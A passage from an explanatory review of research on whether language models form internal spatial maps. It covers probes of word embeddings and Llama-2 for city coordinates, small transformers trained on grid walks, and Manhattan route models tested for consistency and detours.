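A probe avoids the compass problem because the experimenter supplies the true coordinates of some cities. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted a regression to predict coordinates from static Word2Vec embeddings trained on 100 billion words of news. For cities left out of the fitting, the distances between predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.88. Some errors followed cultural associations. The regression put the Pacific islands of Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, with Mauritius and the Seychelles, and moved Central American countries towards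 South America.

*Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) measured the errors in kilometres for 316 cities. The median error was 1,159 km for vectors from latent semantic analysis and 2,116 km for vectors from GloVe, another widely used program, compared with about 10,000 km for random vectors. The worst errors came from names that usually refer to something else, such as "Kobe", which in most English text means the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

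Probes recovered little more geography from early language models than from word statistics alone. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared Word2Vec with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities. Each model's score was the percentage by which its probe's average error fell below that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec scored 67 per cent, the larger BERT 59 and GPT-2 42. With a linear probe, the larger BERT was slightly ahead of Word2Vec (56 against 50 per cent). Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 km. However, Liétard and colleagues found that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the smaller ones, and Gurnee and Tegmark's Llama-2 scores later fitted that trend.

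### Why neighbouring places share vocabulary

Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries, but a bridge connects them, and people who write about the bridge tend to name both cities. Liétard and colleagues suggest that a shared municipality, a flood that hit both places, or a development project links other places in text. Places in the same country share far more, including a language, a currency and a government.

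Static embeddings turn these overlaps into numbers. For any two words i and j, one can compare how often they occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

Suppose "Memphis" and "Nashville" each occur in one passage in 10,000. If the two names occurred independently, one passage in 100 million would contain both. If one in a million does, the ratio is 100 and the PMI (pointwise mutual information) is about 4.6. Word2Vec and similar programs in effect compress a table of these values for every pair of words into a few hundred numbers per word.

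Karkada and colleagues show how a layout can emerge from this table even when texts rarely name two places together. Their worked example is the calendar. "Ski" is most common in text about winter and "hurricane" in text about late summer, so each word has its own centre in the year. If the subject of a text affects its words in this way, then

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(distance between the centres of i and j)]

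where K is largest when the distance is small. They tested this by deleting all the joint occurrences of two months from the statistics of Wikipedia. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because the remaining seasonal words were enough to fix their positions. They argue that geography works the same way, with many words tied to particular regions. A vector for Memphis could then end up near the one for Nashville without a single sentence that mentions both.

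The theory also implies that a word's rough position is much easier to recover than its exact one. The strongest components of the vectors vary slowly across the map, and finer detail depends on many weaker components. For places on an idealised two-dimensional grid, the squared error of the best linear probe is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of components, so halving that error takes about four times as many components.

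To find which words carry the geographic signal, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to those of place names further north, south, east or west. The vectors for eastern places are more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors for western places to those for "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Southern places are closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". These similarities have correlations of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude, although none of these words is a coordinate.

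### Llama-2 against word vectors

Barenholtz's main experiment repeats the Llama-2 analysis with the same places and the same training-test split, but replaces the activations with static embeddings. For a name of several words, the simplest method averages the vectors of the words, so the vector for Moscow, Idaho, partly reflects the Russian capital. A second method uses Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article and so keeps the two Moscows separate. The table covers the 5,984 test places for which every method has a vector.

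| Source of the numbers | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Fixed word associations therefore account for about half the variance in coordinates, and specifying which place each name refers to closes about 70 per cent of the remaining gap to Llama-2. The comparison is uneven because Llama-2 has to identify the place from its name alone, whereas the article vectors are already matched to the right place. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz presents them as proof that associations can predict coordinates this well, but doesn't suggest that they do what a language model does.

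The article vectors and Pythia have nearly the same R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² is based on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can cancel out many good predictions. Pythia probably makes more of these huge mistakes and is much closer the rest of the time. Judged by median error, both language models are clearly better than the static vectors.

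Their advantage also comes from processing the name, not from better starting word vectors. In Llama-2, before the first layer, the vector for the name's last token predicts latitude with an R² of only 0.49 and longitude with an R² of 0.56. Averaging the starting vectors of all the name's tokens raises these to 0.53 and 0.60. The rest of the accuracy appears as the layers combine the parts of the name and add what the model has learned about the place.

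Barenholtz tested how much of the information a probe can read is common to both kinds of vector. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the static embeddings. This removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions barely changed R². Most of the information the probe reads in Llama-2 is therefore also in the static embeddings.

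### How far the country alone goes

Much of that shared information is probably just which country a place is in. Barenholtz tested how well country alone predicts location, using a predictor that looks up a place's true country and returns the average position of that country's places in the training set, so Marseille and Lille get the same coordinates. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the 0.88 that Llama-2-7B scores on both coordinates when all the test places covered by GloVe are included.

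For example, a northern country might have cities at latitudes 60, 55 and 50, and a southern one might have cities at 20, 15 and 10. The table compares three sets of predictions.

| City | True latitude | Country average | Order reversed | Order right, countries misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (north) | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| B (north) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 40 |
| C (north) | 50 | 55 | 60 | 35 |
| D (south) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 35 |
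| E (south) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| F (south) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **R²** | | **0.96** | **0.84** | **0.46** |

The average of the six true latitudes is 35, and their squared distances from it add up to 2,500. Guessing the country average for each city is wrong by 5 degrees for four cities, so the total squared error is 4 × 25 = 100 and R² is 1 − 100/2,500 = 0.96, even though this predictor doesn't show whether A is north of C. Reversing the north-south order of the cities in each country makes four errors of 10 degrees, and R² is still 0.84. The last column puts the cities of each country in the right order and at the right distances from one another, but moves both countries 15 degrees towards the middle. It has by far the lowest score of the three, although it would be the most useful for travelling around either country.

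Real countries resemble these two in that about 96 per cent of the variation in the list's latitudes and longitudes lies between countries. In one check, Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for all the places in the same true country. This erased everything the probe had found about differences within countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. It rose because averaging also corrected places that the probe had put in the wrong country, and this gain outweighed the loss of detail within countries. In another check, he removed from the activations whatever a linear formula could predict from the country, and R² fell to 0.01 or less.

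A model still has to learn that Toulouse is in France, and static embeddings capture this kind of fact less well than Llama-2 does. But a list of places sorted by country is more like an address book than a cognitive map, and it is hard to distinguish the two using the probe's R².

### Order within countries

A better test of a map is whether it places things correctly within a country, such as putting Lille north of Marseille. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true positions and correlated what was left. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and near zero (0.06 and 0.05) for GloVe. The article vectors did about as well as Pythia on the places they cover.

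Llama-2's lead here is statistically reliable but small. A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variation in latitude within countries, and 0.23 to about 5 per cent.

However, the ordinary probe may understate the geographic information in Llama-2's activations. When Barenholtz removed the country information from the activations and fitted a new probe to what remained, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. This is probably because the ordinary probe is fitted to reduce the total squared error, nearly all of which comes from differences between countries, so getting the order of French towns right barely improves the fit. Once those differences are gone, the new probe's weights can be fitted to the order within countries. Static embeddings also account for part of this ordering. Removing their contribution lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39,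 while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

This is the strongest point in Llama-2's favour in the comparison. The same weights are used for every country, so the activations must encode north and south in a partly similar way in many of them. However, the country explanation could also apply at the level of states and provinces. Many of the names on the list include a state or province, and a model that sorts American places by state would get a good correlation within the United States even if it didn't order the places within each state. Repeating the analysis with states and provinces removed would show how much of the 0.55 remains.

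### Whole continents left out

When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, their probe was still trained on the country's neighbours. Barenholtz removed the neighbours too by leaving out a whole continent at a time. Predictions from every kind of vector were then worse than guessing the average position every time, which gives a negative R². For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. It was −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors.

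With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 152 degrees, roughly the difference between Chicago and western Pakistan. It did reasonably well on the latitude of Asian places, with a median error of 6.5 degrees. With random splits, by comparison, the median error was about 3 degrees for latitude and 8 for longitude.

The result counts against the simplest kind of map in Llama-2, in which one direction in the activations represents north and another represents east everywhere on Earth. With such a map, a probe fitted to four continents should work on the fifth. The result does not rule out a more complicated layout. If positions are encoded as waves, as Karkada and colleagues propose, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a wave will give wrong positions beyond the next crest. The break in longitude at 180 degrees may add to the errors, and a probe that predicts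 positions on a globe might do better. Still, anyone who claims the model has a single consistent world map has to explain why a probe can't extend it to a new continent.

### What a probing study now needs

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal maps. The comparison includes no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and larger models may order places within countries more accurately or generalize better to new continents. It also covers only what a probe can read from the activations, so it doesn't address experiments that change the activations or test how a model behaves.

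A model that builds a layout from co-occurrence statistics and then uses it to work out new directions has a cognitive map by the definition used here. Learning the layout from word associations doesn't disqualify it, since people also learn a good deal of geography by reading and use it to plan trips. But Barenholtz's result shows that a high R² isn't enough to infer such a map, because static embeddings get a fairly high R² and have no way of using the information.

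A probing study therefore needs to test static embeddings on the same places and report the kind of advantage the model has over them, as well as its size. Barenholtz recommends both steps, and the baseline is easy to run because it doesn't require access to the model. For geography, studies should also report, alongside R², the score from predicting each place's country average and the correlation within countries. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a better model has a finer map or just makes fewer mistakes about which country a place is in.

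Barenholtz suggests testing places whose location conflicts with what their names or the surrounding words imply. St. Petersburg, Florida, is a mild real example, and an experimenter could create a stronger one by describing an invented town with a Russian name in southern Chile. If the probe's reading follows the description, a fixed vector for the name can't explain the result.

Whole regions should also be left out of the training set. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, models described locations from the training set and from parts of Los Angeles and London that had been left out of it. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions they had already seen, but those that received a continuous code did better in the missing areas, so a test on familiar locations alone would have favoured the wrong method.

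## Small models trained on walks through a grid

Real place names carry so many associations that it is hard to tell whether a model has built a map or memorized separate facts about each place. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing places with meaningless names. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, on small grids instead of ordinary text.

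### New names for every grid

Each training grid had four rows and four columns, and each of its 16 places had a random two-letter name. The model read names and moves in turn, for example:

qk EAST bt SOUTH mw WEST zd NORTH

The next item should be "qk", because the four moves trace a square and end where they began. The walk has never gone from zd to qk, so the model can't copy the answer from an earlier occurrence of that step. If the last word were WEST instead, the walk would reach a place it had not visited, and nobody could predict its name.

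The place names changed with every sequence. There are 676 possible two-letter names, so if all were in use, each would appear in roughly 24,000 of the million training grids, in every part of the grid. Remembering where "qk" was in other grids is therefore useless, and so are the word associations that explain much of what probes find in Llama-2. The model has to infer the arrangement from the current sequence. But the square layout never changes, so the model can learn during training that north undoes south and that a row has four places.

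Baumgartner and colleagues trained three models. The random-walk model learned to predict each next move and name in aimless walks of 120 steps. The tour planner read a tour that visited all 16 places once, followed by a start and a goal, and had to write a shortest path between them. Its training corrected errors only in the path, not in the tour.

The third model, the retrained planner, began as a copy of the tour planner. It continued training to produce shortest paths, but its input was now random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of complete tours. These walks always included every place that a shortest path might pass through. The model was never trained to predict the walks themselves.

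### Legal steps and shortest paths

The random-walk model trained only on 4×4 grids, but it predicted a correct next step 98.3 per cent of the time on 5×5 grids. It was also right every time it had to complete a tour of the whole grid by returning to the start.

The model's accuracy depended on how much of the walk it had read. It was 100 per cent after two or three steps, fell to 71 per cent at around 11, and was back above 96 per cent beyond 30. Over the same range, the model gradually lost a slight preference for reversing its last step. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that it begins with a simple rule, to reverse the last step, and switches to a map once it has seen enough of the grid.

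Turning back is always legal, and the name of the previous place is always available. A model that only turned back would score 100 per cent at every length, so high accuracy alone is not evidence of a map. The later scores are impressive because the model's preference for turning back had almost disappeared by then. Even at the start, it was only 0.114 logits (the scores from which a model calculates probabilities), which made turning back about 12 per cent more likely than the average alternative. That is enough to decide the model's first choice when the other moves are nearly tied.

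The dip may not mark a change of strategy. A direction picked at random on a 4×4 grid is legal about 79 per cent of the time, so a score of 71 per cent would be worse than guessing if only the direction counted. But the model also has to name the place it reaches, and after 11 steps many legal moves lead to places whose names have not yet appeared. Some of the errors may therefore have been unavoidable. Early in a walk, a predictor with a single strategy would also favour turning back, because any other move might lead off the grid. It would stop favouring this as the edges became clear.

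The planners had a harder task, because one wrong step spoils a path.

| Test | Tour planner | Retrained planner |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid, the kind of context used in training | 100% | over 97% |
| 5×5 grid, neighbouring places | 83% | 95% |
| 5×5 grid, from one edge to the opposite edge | 3.6% | 78% |
| 5×5 grid, eight steps apart | 0% | 22% |

A path between opposite edges of a 5×5 grid takes four moves in the same direction, which is impossible on a 4×4 grid. The tour planner's 3.6 per cent is a score for whole paths and the random-walk model's 98.3 per cent is a score for single steps, so the two are not directly comparable. But the difference is too large to come from the scoring alone. Four independent steps at 98.3 per cent would give a correct path 93 per cent of the time, while a success rate of 3.6 per cent corresponds to about 44 per cent per step.

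The tour planner also scored 0 per cent whenever its context was not 16 places long, so it had evidently learned the format of its training examples as much as it had learned about space.

### Where the position is stored

Baumgartner and colleagues looked for a layout inside the random-walk model by fitting linear probes that predict a place's row and column from the activations at its name. R² rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to about 0.93 in layer 8. Column numbers from 0 to 3 have a variance of 1.25, and the layer 8 probe leaves about 7 per cent of that unexplained, so its typical error is √(0.07 × 1.25), or about 0.3 of a grid step. That is usually accurate enough to identify the right square. The names contain no clue to where the places are on the grid, so this is much better evidence of a computed layout than a similar R² for cities.

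Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the probe's directions for rows and columns were almost perpendicular, about 92 degrees apart, and took this as a sign of a true coordinate system. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 small has 768 activations per token, and two random directions in a space that large are typically within about two degrees of a right angle.

By the last two layers, the four central places, from which every move is legal, had merged into a single cluster, and places on the edges were now grouped by the moves they allow. This makes sense because, when the network is about to choose a direction, the possible moves matter more than its position on the grid. The tour planner's activations had a different flaw in that they were nearly the same for places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid, so the planner may have been exploiting a symmetry in its training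 tours.

A model might not use a layout that can be read from its activations, so Baumgartner and colleagues also tested when the random-walk model stops depending on the record of its moves. They gave it walks that form a loop and asked it for the final name. They set the activations of all the earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer, leaving the names and the latest direction intact.

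Suppose they do this at layer 5. The earlier layers have already run normally and may have copied information from the direction words to the names. From layer 5 onwards, the original directions are gone, so the model can answer correctly only if the information it needs from them is already stored elsewhere.

For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when the directions were erased in the early layers and jumped to 100 per cent when they were erased at layer 8 or later. The early failure is expected, because names alone don't determine the shape of a walk. It also shows that the model wasn't simply repeating the first name in the loop, which is always the right answer, since it could have done that without the directions. By layer 8, the model has combined the moves into something it can use without the directions, at the same depth where the coordinates are most readable.

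The results were different for going one step out and back, where accuracy reached 65 per cent with the erasure at layer 1 and 100 per cent at layer 2. Several attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier tokens) in layer 1 look up the place before the current one, which is all this task requires. So the model does have a separate quick routine for turning back, whatever caused the dip in accuracy.

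When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the directions in the planners' contexts, accuracy recovered gradually as the erasure moved to later layers. This pattern is expected if a model uses the list of moves in every layer, because each layer that runs before the erasure contributes a little more to the answer. The researchers concluded that the planners work out positions by continual path integration and never build a map that can replace the list.

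This is a reasonable interpretation, but the two curves come from different tasks. The random-walk model had to name one place, while the planners had to write several correct steps in a row. If short paths recover suddenly at layer 4 and long ones at layer 9, the average over all paths will still rise gradually. Plotting each path length separately would help decide between the explanations.

The retrained planner depended on the directions in the same gradual way as the tour planner, but it scored 78 per cent between opposite edges, compared with the tour planner's 3.6 per cent. The tour planner's failure on larger grids therefore can't be due only to the lack of a self-sufficient map. Training on more varied examples was enough to remove most of that failure.

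### Does exploring produce better maps?

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to whether their training data was exploratory or goal-directed. This explanation is plausible because a random walk can go to any neighbour of the current place next and often returns to places it has visited, so predicting it well requires knowing all the neighbours. A complete tour, by contrast, never revisits a place, and a shortest path shows only a few useful links.

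However, the experiment changes several things at once. The random-walk model was trained to predict everything it read, in sequences of 120 steps, while the planners were trained to predict only the final path and mostly saw shorter contexts. Training a model to predict random walks and then to plan from them would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the task.

A comparison on a much larger map gave a similar result and avoided some of these complications. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined models that other researchers had trained on routes through Manhattan. In the model trained on random walks, the activations reliably identified the current position at 99.6 per cent of intersections. The figure was 12.7 per cent for a smaller model trained on shortest paths and 17.1 per cent for one trained on shortest paths with some added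 noise.

The noisy-path model is the fairer comparison, because it was the same size as the random-walk model and was trained on more data, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion. Both shortest-path models still had a usable internal signal for the direction of the goal, apparently as a result of goal-directed training, but they lacked a good record of their own position.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all current language models, with only one or two layers. They were trained on walks that had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps, and the training sequences contained moves but no place names. After the first attention step, the activations encoded the number of steps so far and the walker's coordinates divided by that number. Together these are enough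 to predict the rest of the walk, and are more information than predicting only the next move requires.

A transformer can easily calculate a coordinate divided by the number of steps, because this is the average move and attention takes weighted averages over earlier tokens. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running state, predicted the walks equally well but had no separate stage with such clear coordinates. Predicting random walks well therefore does not require a network to organize its knowledge as a map.

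### What the random-walk model passes

The loops are a fair test of whether the model can handle new routes. The walk has never taken the last step before, and because the names are new, the model can't have memorized that step in training. Path integration, or adding up the moves, gives a position, but the model also has to match that position to the right name from earlier in the walk. To do this it needs some record of where earlier places are, and in a 12-step loop that record has to be consistent all the way round.

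The new route is still only one step long, in a direction the experimenter supplies. The tests did not check whether the model could give the direction from one place to another on the far side of the grid, or find a way around a blocked link. Tests of those abilities would be closer to the ones Tolman and colleagues gave their rats.

Baumgartner and colleagues report no test in which the random-walk model has to reach a goal, so it remains open whether the model can use what it learned for new purposes. Loops and tours are unusual walks, but to complete one the model still only has to predict what comes next, as it was trained to do. An equivalent of the latent-learning experiments on rats would train the random-walk model briefly on shortest paths and test whether it learns them faster than a new model. The retrained planner was trained in the opposite order, on shortest paths first and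 then on random walks.

The evidence for causal use is better but incomplete. Baumgartner and colleagues took the layer 1 attention output at a direction word and copied it into a different walk. In 97.4 per cent of trials, the model then named the place that lay in the copied direction from its position in that walk. This shows that the model uses an internal signal for "go east" that works anywhere on the grid. The erasure experiment also shows that the model comes to rely on something other than the original list of moves.

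Neither experiment changes the coordinates. The decisive test would shift the activations for a place from column 1 to column 3 along the probe's direction and check whether the model then names the neighbours of the new square. Beckmann and colleagues did something close to this with the Manhattan model and succeeded in most cases, so the small-grid model may well use its coordinates too.

### From small grids to general language models

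A 124-million-parameter network trained only on a million grids shows what a transformer can learn, but it doesn't show that chatbots have learned the same thing. Ordinary text rarely contains long random walks with every move labelled, and a 4×4 grid has only 16 places and 24 links. What the network learns may also not be specific to space. Baumgartner and colleagues follow the approach of *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026), which presents a model of human memory in which a language model represents the neocortex. That language model learned to infer new family relationships as well as new spatial ones.

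General-purpose language models can at least form an internal grid from a walk. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2025) introduced the standard test. Park and colleagues arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" in a grid and gave a language model a long random walk through them, without naming the directions. As the walk went on, the model's activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until the arrangement of the activations resembled the grid.

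The simplest explanation is that the model finds earlier occurrences of the current word and copies what came after them. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026) tests this by comparing a grid with a ring, which has fewer links. If the model were only copying, it should not need disproportionately more text for the grid, but the results are not consistent with copying alone. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a model that had read a long walk on a 6×6 grid could distinguish neighbours from other words in a new, short test walk. A cognitive graph would be enough to explain both results.

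Using the grid for another task is much harder. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families a random walk, then several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and asked them to apply the rule to another word. The models reached about 40 per cent accuracy on 4×4 grids and generally did worse on 5×5 ones, although their activations reflected the layout. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent on the 4×4 grids, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

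The grid-like arrangement was also weaker in the activations for the example pairs than for the same words in the walk. The models had formed a layout but mostly failed to carry it over to the new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out a chain of thought before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Stronger models have since been released, so this result describes the best systems of 2025.

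Worked examples partly correct this failure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the question, each with its own walk, rule and answers. Every example placed the words in different positions, so the model could not copy the arrangement. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, and examples from grids of a different shape also helped.

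Worked examples in the prompt did not make the layout easier to read from the activations, but they made the models rely on it more. Matsutani and colleagues erased the part of the activations that encodes the grid and compared the damage with that from erasing an unrelated part of the same size. The extra damage was greater when the prompt included worked examples. They describe the use of the layout as still partial, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely words. Baumgartner's random-walk model could learn to use its layout from a million grids, whereas a general model may have to learn from a few examples in the prompt that the layout is relevant.

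## Models trained on streets: Manhattan taxi rides and described cities

The grid-walk models had to work out a new layout for every sequence, but a city's streets stay the same. A model trained on millions of routes through one city could therefore store the layout in its weights, or it could store many fragments of routes and join them up. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on routes through Manhattan and devised tests to tell these possibilities apart.

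### Taxi routes as training data

The street network has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of a code for the origin, a code for the destination, a list of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, and a marker for the end of the trip, in that order. The models use the GPT-2 architecture and receive no coordinates, street names or lists of neighbouring junctions.

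Vafa and colleagues generated three sets of routes and trained a separate model on each. For the first set, they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 and calculated the shortest path between them. For the second, they added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and calculated the shortest paths again. The third set was random walks, with the last junction of each walk as its destination.

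All three models looked competent. For pairs of origin and destination not in the training data, they produced legal routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The next turn they predicted was legal in nearly every case. A linear probe identified the current junction from the last layer's activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

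### Two tests of consistency

A model can pass these checks without a map. Suppose a town has four junctions in a row from west to east, A, B, C and D, with two-way streets between neighbours. The only legal move is east at A and west at D, and both are legal at B and C. If a model makes a legal first move and then reverses direction after every move, every later move is also legal, even though the model has no information about where anything is.

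Vafa and colleagues call their first measure sequence compression. It tests whether a model accepts the same continuations after different routes that end at the same junction and have the same destination. Suppose the destination is D. "Start at A, go east" and "start at C, go west" both end at B, so the model should accept "east, east, end" after either. The turn-round model fails because it continues the first route with west and the second with east.

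The second measure, sequence distinction, checks whether a model separates routes that end at different junctions. "Start at A, go east" ends at B, and "start at B, go east" ends at C. Telling these routes apart takes two more moves, because east and west are legal at both junctions. "East, east" leads from B to D but runs off the end of the street from C, so a model with the right map should accept it after the first route only. The turn-round model gives both routes the same continuation, so it treats B and C as one place. Distinction has two scores: recall, the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real.

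A language model gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a move as accepted only if its probability was at least 1 per cent. To test compression on a pair of routes, they sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if any move in any of the 30 fell below the threshold.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
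|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

(The next-turn scores are rounded, and no model was perfect.)

Next-turn accuracy did not reveal the problem because many junctions in Manhattan allow the same turns, so a model can confuse them and still make a legal move. When Vafa and colleagues limited the continuations to one move, the random-walk model's compression score rose from 0.50 to 1.00. The probe did not reveal the problem either, because the model's predictions many moves later need not depend on the position that a probe can read.

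The compression test is very strict, though. If a typical continuation has 70 moves, 30 continuations contain about 2,100 moves. If the moves were independent, a model that made only one bad move in about 3,000 would fail half the time. The threshold also matters more than Vafa and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusions stable. When the threshold is lowered from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the random-walk model scores a respectable 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. At one in a million, compression reaches 0.99 but recall drops to 0.11, because the model accepts almost anything. The two shortest-path models do badly at every setting. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this kind of testing with a method that needs no such threshold.

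### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of junctions, many of them further apart than in training, and about 20 per cent of the random-walk model's routes were invalid. An algorithm then drew the streets, keeping every junction in its true place and using real streets wherever it could. Where a route made an illegal move, the algorithm added a false street to the junction within half a mile that allowed the most of the route's remaining moves. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers above the streets between their ends.

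As a control, the researchers took correct routes, relabelled one random move in each of 20 per cent of them, and drew a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the model was not simply making occasional slips with the right map. But a relabelled move leaves the rest of the route intact, so the algorithm can account for it with a short false street. If a model loses its position, its next moves may fit another part of the city, and the algorithm has to draw a long false street to get there. The control therefore counts against isolated slips, but the model could still have a good map and lose track of where it is.

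The detour test matters more in practice. While a model was producing a route, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The test resembles the blocked-path experiments on rats, except that the experimenter changes the model's moves instead of blocking its path. The table shows the share of routes that were valid when the replacement moves were random.

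| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest paths average about 39 moves, so at a detour rate of 1 per cent only about a third of them (1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.32) would contain any detour. About 30 per cent of the routes failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk model still produced mostly valid routes until detours made up most of the route. When Vafa and colleagues replaced moves with the legal move that the model considered least likely, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time at 50 per cent detours and 51 per cent of the time at 75 per cent.

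The type of training route therefore made a large difference. Random walks are full of pointless turns, so they show what to do after a mistake, which shortest paths never do. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa gives the same explanation for this result, that random games include the bad moves champions avoid.

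### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann and colleagues replied to Vafa's interpretation by examining the inside of the random-walk model. They argue that an illegal turn can have two causes. The model's map may be wrong, or the map may be right and the model may have lost track of its position on it. Researchers can distinguish these causes by looking at the model's activations, but not from its output alone.

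For each junction, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to get a characteristic pattern of numbers. To test whether the model uses these patterns, they took a route that had reached a junction one move from the goal. They then subtracted that junction's pattern and added that of another junction, also one move from the goal but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model chose the move that would be right from the new position, compared with 8 per cent when they used the patterns of random junctions.

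The model's activations also encode the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted a junction's pattern and then supplied a move, the correct next junction's pattern grew most for 77 per cent of 8,934 streets. By itself, this would be only a cognitive graph, a list of links between junctions. But the activations also contain what they call a goal compass, a signal for the straight-line direction from the current junction to the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. Without this signal, the share of trips that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of the moves remained legal. A list of links does not provide straight-line directions, so the model has at least some of what distinguishes a map from a graph.

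The junction patterns also predict latitude and longitude, with an R² of 0.988 for junctions left out of the fitting. An untrained network of the same design reaches about 0.5, probably because the origins and destinations of routes through a junction tend to be near it. Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

A model with all this can still make illegal turns because it has to fit patterns for more than 4,500 junctions into 1,600 activations, so the patterns overlap. Normally the true junction's pattern is by far the strongest. When it weakens, background activity can make a wrong junction's pattern the strongest, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal at the wrong junction. Junctions with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups don't immediately cause an illegal turn. This helps explain why next-turn accuracy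 is such a poor test.

The true pattern weakens most when a route is at least 60 moves long so far and has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary routes and 5.4 per cent of the long trips used to reconstruct the map, but account for 57 per cent of the trips that ended in an illegal move. Repeated detours also put the model in this situation.

Beckmann and colleagues raise a similar objection to the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, they could identify the correct shared junction at the end of both routes from the activations. The failures came later, during the long continuations. When they kept the same routes but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The compression test therefore partly measures how long the model can keep track of its position, not only whether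 it treats two routes as ending at the same junction.

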